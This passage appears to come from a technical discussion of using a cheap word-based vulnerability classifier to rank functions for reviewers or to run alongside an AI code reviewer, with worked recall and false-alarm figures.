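A first stage takes a few milliseconds per function, so its value depends mainly on whether it directs a scarcer resource, such as reviewers' time, better than the alternatives. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 functions are vulnerable and reviewers can read 177 of the 1,000. They would read about 11 of the vulnerable functions if they read the 177 that the word-based classifier flags, compared with three or four if they chose at random. They would have to read over 500 randomly chosen functions to do as well as the classifier.

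Even a poor detector is useful for ordering review when reviewers can read only a small part of the code. A team should compare it with methods that are as easy to run, such as starting with the longest functions or with the static analyser's warnings. It should also measure the improvement on its own agents' code, because the reported error rates come from human-written code.

The same filter is harmful if the next check could examine everything. If an AI reviewer has enough computing time for all 1,000 functions, putting the word-based classifier in front of it would save time but keep nine of the 20 vulnerable functions from being reviewed. It would be better to have the reviewer examine every function and use the detector's scores only to choose which ones to examine again or for longer.

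The detector could also run alongside the AI reviewer as an additional check. Its overall recall then matters less than its recall on the faults that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer finds 16 of the 20 vulnerable functions and its errors are independent of the word-based classifier's, the classifier would find about two of the remaining four and raise 166 false alarms. If both tend to miss the same faults, the classifier would find fewer but raise just as many false alarms.
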